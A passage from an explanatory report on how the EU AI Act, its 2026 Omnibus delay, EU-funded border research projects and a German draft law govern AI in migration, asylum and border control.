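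The scorecard adds that suppliers to police and migration authorities need not register when they use this exception. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 49*, they apparently must register, but in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Their entry does not have to explain why the system is not high-risk, so a supervisor who wants to know has to ask for the supplier's assessment.

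High-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control are listed in the same closed section, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the details that the entries may omit, including the description of the system's data and operating logic and the summary of the authority's impact assessment. This arrangement is a compromise between Parliament's position and the Council's. It gives supervisors a list, but a lawyer whose client has been refused entry cannot use it to find out whether the authority uses a risk score.

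The final law also keeps the Council's waiver of the two-person check on biometric matches. The European Commission's *Article 14* shows that the waiver applies to police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The general duty of human oversight remains, so one officer must still be able to reject the match.

The coalition is right that a European company may sell abroad a system whose use Article 5 bans in the EU. The Act covers suppliers that put AI on the EU market or into service there, and the authorities and companies that use it in the EU. It can also apply to a foreign authority if the system's output is used in the EU, but it exempts foreign authorities that cooperate with EU police or courts under an agreement with adequate safeguards. This matters because campaigners fear that countries outside the EU will use forecasting and surveillance software to stop people before they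 reach Europe.

### The AI Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, a new law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed the law on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the law firm Arthur Cox dates the political agreement on the delay to 7 May 2026.

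The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the supporters' reasons. The technical standards that suppliers need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. On this view, starting on time would have raised costs without good reason. The argument is fair for accuracy tests or cybersecurity, where a supplier needs to know what counts as enough. It is less convincing for the impact assessment, which the Omnibus also postpones, since a border authority can describe the risks to travellers without a technical standard.

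AlgorithmWatch was among the organisations that urged lawmakers to reject the Omnibus. The 2024 scorecard had already objected to long transition periods because they give authorities time to "normalise the use of surveillance technology". The delay strengthens that objection, because systems already in use when the duties start get extra time. A border authority that introduces a lie detector in November 2027 would have had to comply immediately under the old dates. Now it has until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly before then. If one unit of a model is in service before the duties start, later units of the same model get the same extra time.

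Article 111 sets a separate deadline for the large-scale EU IT systems. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current wording, under which AI components that enter service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030. The coalition criticised the 2030 date, but the Commission's and Council's drafts had both contained no final date. For systems already in use, the deadline for the databases is now only about five months later than the one for other public authorities, so the double standard that the campaigners denounced in 2022 has mostly disappeared. The Article 5 bans have applied to all systems, including the databases, since 2 February 2025.

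The Omnibus postponed the article that defines high-risk systems but not the article on registration, so authorities have little to register before December 2027.

Other changes are smaller. Suppliers that rely on the Article 6(3) exception must still register, but give fewer details. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, now request a system's documents through the supervisory authority, which must help them without undue delay. Authorities that use a high-risk system may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect bias, but the new provision does not oblige them to look for bias.

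Lawmakers also added two bans to Article 5, the list of prohibited practices, but again left out migration. The new bans cover AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the Act is too weak. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only provided more time. Smuha finds valid concerns both among those who consider the Act too burdensome and those who consider it insufficient. Both judge the law as a whole, and the case for lighter duties on companies does not settle how much supervision border authorities need. Niovi Vavoula and Derya Ozkul, two of the researchers who signed the coalition's statement, share its verdict on migration.

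### Three systems under the current law

| System | Status | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector in a border interview | High-risk | Supplier: risk management, testing, documentation. Authority: human oversight, impact assessment, non-public registration | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2030 if already in use by then |
| ETIAS risk screening | High-risk if AI helps to produce the risk flags | The same | 31 December 2030 if in service before 2 August 2027 |
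| Forecast of migration flows | Neither banned nor high-risk | Support for staff's AI literacy | Already applies |

In the Commission's example, a lie detector analyses a traveller's words and behaviour during an interview and gives the officer a "supplementary credibility indicator". The detector is high-risk even though the officer makes the decision. On this point the Act goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR. Authorities may already have to tell travellers when they use such a detector. Since August 2026, they have had to inform people on whom they use emotion recognition, except with systems that the law permits for fighting crime. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions from biometric data, so it probably covers a detector that reads faces.

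The Council's narrower definition of AI, which the final law largely follows, might have left ETIAS screening outside the Act. The Commission's examples mostly close that gap. If AI derives the indicators from past data, such as overstay rates by route and season, and a simple rule-based program then applies them to named travellers, the combination is high-risk. If officials chose the indicators by hand and no AI was used at any stage, the screening could still fall outside the Act. These examples are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could disagree.

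According to the European Commission, a tool that forecasts migration flows from aggregate data is outside the high-risk list because it does not assess any identifiable person. A forecast used to send a patrol to a place near the border is therefore not high-risk, even though a watchtower that spots a group there a day later and alerts the patrol would be.

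## Do the exemptions matter in practice?

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) already uses software that probably counts as high-risk under the AI Act, and it has until August 2030 to comply because the deadlines were postponed. The office began introducing dialect recognition in 2017, according to Köver and Biselli's *Automatisiert ins Risiko* (2026). The software uses a speech sample to estimate where an asylum applicant comes from. Annex III covers AI that helps officials examine asylum applications, which seems to include this software.

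BAMF also uses software to analyse asylum applications and extract data from applicants' phones. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, judges these tools expensive, error-prone and rarely helpful. Law other than the AI Act has already restricted the phone analysis. In February 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that BAMF may not routinely analyse asylum seekers' phones. Nearly two years later, Mrkaja still described extracting phone data as a mass practice, so the ruling evidently did not end it.

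None of these tools decides an asylum claim by itself. They supply material to an official, and Article 22 of the GDPR largely does not restrict this arrangement.

Evidence from elsewhere in Europe is patchier. Chiusi told Lea in 2024 that the EU's large databases used automated fingerprinting and that drones were in use in many places, while other projects were still developing migration forecasts and exploring lie detectors. *Algorithmic Migration* (2026), from the German think tank SWP, describes digital and AI-based systems as shaping every phase of migration, but this includes ordinary digital platforms, so it gives little indication of how much AI border authorities use.

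### "Automation on the Move"

Chiusi's project for AlgorithmWatch, "Automation on the Move", tried to find out what EU research money was producing for the borders. AlgorithmWatch filed access-to-information requests about projects under Horizon 2020 and similar programmes, and did part of the research with ZDF Magazin Royale, a German television show. Chiusi, in *The Automated Fortress Europe*, sets out the results, which include these projects:

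| Project | What it developed | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| ANDROMEDA | Border surveillance, tested in the Evros delta in Greece | Local police kept using equipment after the trial |
| EFFECTOR | Maritime surveillance | Frontex, the EU's border agency, reported bringing results into its own systems |
| D4FLY | Identification by face, iris and body shape | Veridos, the company that led it, said some products were already in use |
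| ROBORDER | Swarms of unmanned vehicles for border patrols | None shown; later projects used its results |
| NESTOR | Surveillance reaching beyond the EU's borders, with sensors, drones and social media analysis | None shown |
| ITFLOWS | Monthly forecasts of asylum applications | None shown |

ANDROMEDA is the best-documented case. Lena Karamanidou, an independent researcher, studied footage from Greek television and matched a pylon and a patrol speedboat to the equipment from the trial. She called this the first concrete link she had found between a particular EU project and particular technology on the ground. The footage shows that the police kept the hardware, but not that it runs AI. If it does use AI to pick out people crossing the border, the Act's new entry on detecting people would cover it.

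Many projects may never get that far. Members of EFFECTOR and another project, COMPASS2020, complained that authorities were slow to adopt surveillance technology. But Frontex has had a formal role since 2020 in helping the Commission put research results to use, and it also evaluates research proposals. The AI Act barely applies at this stage, because it does not cover research and testing before a system enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

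ITFLOWS is the example most directly relevant to a gap in the Act, since the Commission does not regard forecasts from aggregate data as high-risk. The users' board that the project chose to advise it, which included the Red Cross and Oxfam, warned that misuse of the tool could lead to closed borders, violence and propaganda for anti-migration policies. The researchers developed it anyway. Chiusi does not name an authority that has closed a border because of the tool's forecasts, so the harm remains a prediction.

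Horizon 2020 funded only civilian applications, yet the market analysis for ROBORDER, one of its projects, listed "military units" as potential users, and team members presented the system to prospective officers of the Greek Navy. A Commission spokesperson answered that a military audience did not in itself call the civilian nature of the work into question. That is fair, since Chiusi documents an interest in military customers rather than military use. Actual military use would matter under the AI Act, however, because the same patrol vehicle could be covered when border police used it and exempt when a navy used it exclusively for defence.

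Foreign access was also a worry. Basic Thinking's *Grenzkontrollen mit KI* (2024) reports that Belarus took part in at least two projects until Russia attacked Ukraine.

Chiusi's account documents some deployment of these tools, a good deal of research and extensive secrecy. It contains no case in which one of them wrongly stopped an identified traveller.

### What the authorities withheld

The European Research Executive Agency, which manages research grants for the Commission, at first cited public security in refusing to explain how ROBORDER had evaluated its system's performance. It also withheld the names of people involved in the ethics review, to protect their privacy, and argued that disclosure would help the consortium's competitors. It later released the evaluation method.

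NESTOR's grant agreement and annexes arrived with 169 consecutive pages blacked out. CERTH, the Greek research centre that coordinated ROBORDER, did not answer when AlgorithmWatch and the television show asked which ROBORDER components went into REACTION, a later project that Greece's migration ministry coordinates. So Chiusi could show that ROBORDER's results were passed on, but not which ones or how anyone uses them.

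The EU courts had by then ruled on how much of this secrecy is lawful. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, sued the research agency in 2019 over documents about iBorderCtrl, the project with the lie detector. On 15 December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour, in case T-158/19. The court found that the agency had failed to decide on his request for documents about the project's authorisation, and that it had to release general legal and ethical discussion that did not concern the project's tools. The agency could withhold material about those tools to protect the companies' commercial interests, because the judges saw no overriding public interest in releasing it. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal on 7 September 2023.

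So the public can read about the ethics of lie detectors in general, but not the full assessment of this one. A court might give the public interest more weight once an authority used such a tool on real travellers. But someone would first have to know that the authority was using it, and border systems go into the closed part of the AI Act's register. Because of this exemption, researchers and lawyers still depend on requests that the agency can refuse, or on luck with television footage.

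### Germany's draft law

The German cabinet adopted a draft AI Migration Administration Act (KI-Migrationsverwaltungsgesetz) on 29 July 2026, according to Welfens, Flesch and Quante (2026), in *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns*. It would amend the laws on asylum and residence, so it covers visas and residence permits too. The full text, in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), provides for three uses:

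- Authorities could train and test AI on the personal data in their files, including sensitive data such as religion or sexual orientation. They could build their own systems or adapt a supplier's. The explanatory notes want the AI to learn under what conditions an official should decide an asylum application and how to check the evidence.
- Authorities could analyse completed cases for patterns, which the bill calls procedural monitoring. They could ask, for example, whether people with certain characteristics are refused especially often, or whether certain names typically come from one region.
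- Authorities could automatically compare an applicant's statements with public information on the internet. They would need specific grounds to doubt a statement that matters for the decision, and an official would have to assess the result. The comparison may not use biometric data.

The government argues that applications keep rising, that staff cannot process them in reasonable time, and that offices apply the law inconsistently. It rules out hiring more people because of the budget and a shortage of skilled workers. Officials would still make every decision. Joscha Rasch of Hesse's interior ministry told the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, that training AI on existing data was fundamental to faster procedures and more uniform decisions, as MiGAZIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (2026) reports. Associations of local authorities also hoped for relief, but asked for shared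 applications, clear responsibilities and high security standards. The federal integration commissioner also welcomed the use of AI, according to Biselli's *„Es geht um Entscheidungen über Menschenleben“* (2026).

Welfens and colleagues accept that staff shortages and long procedures are real problems, but question the claim about applications. First-time asylum requests fell from 330,000 in 2023 to roughly 130,000 in 2025, though these figures don't cover visas and residence permits. Welfens and colleagues also doubt the government's claim that the plan costs nothing. The government reasons that no authority has to use the new powers, but the German Association for Data Protection expects any authority that does to need extra staff, training and equipment first.

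#### Learning from old decisions

In the dispute over consistency, Yana Gospodinova of the Catholic charity Caritas warned the Bundestag that AI trained mainly on past decisions could repeat their legal errors. In the first half of 2026, 5,338 asylum seekers received protection after BAMF had rejected them, 3,529 through the courts and 1,809 because BAMF changed its own decision. These figures don't give an error rate without the total number of rejections, and some reversals may reflect new events in the country of origin. Still, a tool that agreed perfectly with BAMF's original decisions would have been wrong, or out of date, in thousands of cases. The government could reply that monitoring might uncover human inconsistency, and its notes mention the search for patterns of discrimination as a benefit.

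The bill requires authorities to ensure that "discriminatory algorithms" neither develop nor come into use. Eric Töpfer of the German Institute for Human Rights objected that it does not specify how to measure discrimination or who would check for it (Nicolaus 2026, *KI in Asylverfahren*). The bill also forbids using the results of monitoring for profiling. But the GDPR defines profiling as automated, so if an official reads that forged degrees often come from one university, the ban may not stop them from distrusting every applicant who studied there.

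The critics cite the Netherlands as evidence of harm. In the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and demanded that they repay childcare payments, in some cases five-figure sums. The data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality as a risk indicator, and the government resigned in 2021. The harm was large-scale and documented, but it occurred in welfare, not migration. Nicolaus also says that AI played no part, while Reuter (2026), in *Dutzende Organisationen warnen vor KI bei Migrationsverfahren*, calls it an AI scandal. If Nicolaus is right, the case is a warning about a kind of automated scoring that the AI Act's definition of AI may not cover.

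#### Data and human control

Alexander Steen, a computer scientist at the University of Greifswald, pointed out that deleting asylum files after using them as training data may not be enough, because researchers have recovered names and other personal details from trained language models. An internet check can also leak information, because the search query may reveal something sensitive about the applicant to a third party. In response to the demand for anonymous training data, the government argues that names and birth dates help to test whether a story is plausible, because a name may indicate region, social background or religion. Critics expect discrimination for the same reason.

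In November, more than 30 organisations (37 according to MiGAZIN's *KI in Asylverfahren*, 2026), including AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and the refugee organisation Pro Asyl, called for changes. They want authorities to use personal data only with consent, but applicants, like travellers at a border, can hardly refuse. Their warning about "automation bias", officials' excessive trust in a machine's answer, is more persuasive. Penner made the same point in 2019 in a different setting, and the bill's requirement that humans decide does not remove the risk.

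Franziska Görlitz of the Society for Civil Rights (GFF) argued that without stronger transparency rules, both officials and applicants could miss mistakes, and courts could not review the decisions effectively. The organisations want authorities to tell applicants, before a decision, whether and how AI contributed to it, and to publish which systems they use.

#### Where the AI Act leaves room

The German government does not treat migration as a national security matter outside the Act. Its explanatory notes cite the Act's definition of AI and its rules on training data, so on this point the campaigners' fear has not come true in Germany. Data protection law also limits what the government can do. It needs a new law partly because the GDPR does not let authorities reuse asylum files for training without a legal basis. The power to use data for training excludes data passed on by welfare agencies,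 because German social law forbids reusing it.

The leeway comes mainly from the timetable. The German law would take effect the day after its promulgation, so BAMF could put a high-risk tool into service before December 2027 and have until August 2030 to comply. The organisations complain that the bill does not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Act's own requirement applies directly, so the bill need not repeat it, but nothing in the bill covers the period before that requirement takes effect. The government plans an evaluation at least every five years once the applications are running, so the first could come even later.

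Procedural monitoring may be exempt from the high-risk duties. It looks for patterns in past decisions, one of the tasks that Article 6(3) can exempt, and the bill's ban on profiling would help an authority claim that exemption. The bill also covers simple rule-based programs, many of which fall outside the Act. The internet check, by contrast, is probably high-risk if it uses AI to test an asylum seeker's account.

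The foreign and interior ministries had wanted the Bundestag to pass a law before the summer break of 2026, according to the Auswärtiges Amt's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Visumverfahren* (2025). But the Bundestag scheduled the first debate for 8 October, according to Eikmanns's *Gesetzesvorhaben im Bundestag* (2026). Its interior committee heard experts on 23 November. Their views ranged from clear approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zu KI in der Migrationsverwaltung umstritten* (2026). The bill was still before parliament on 26 November.
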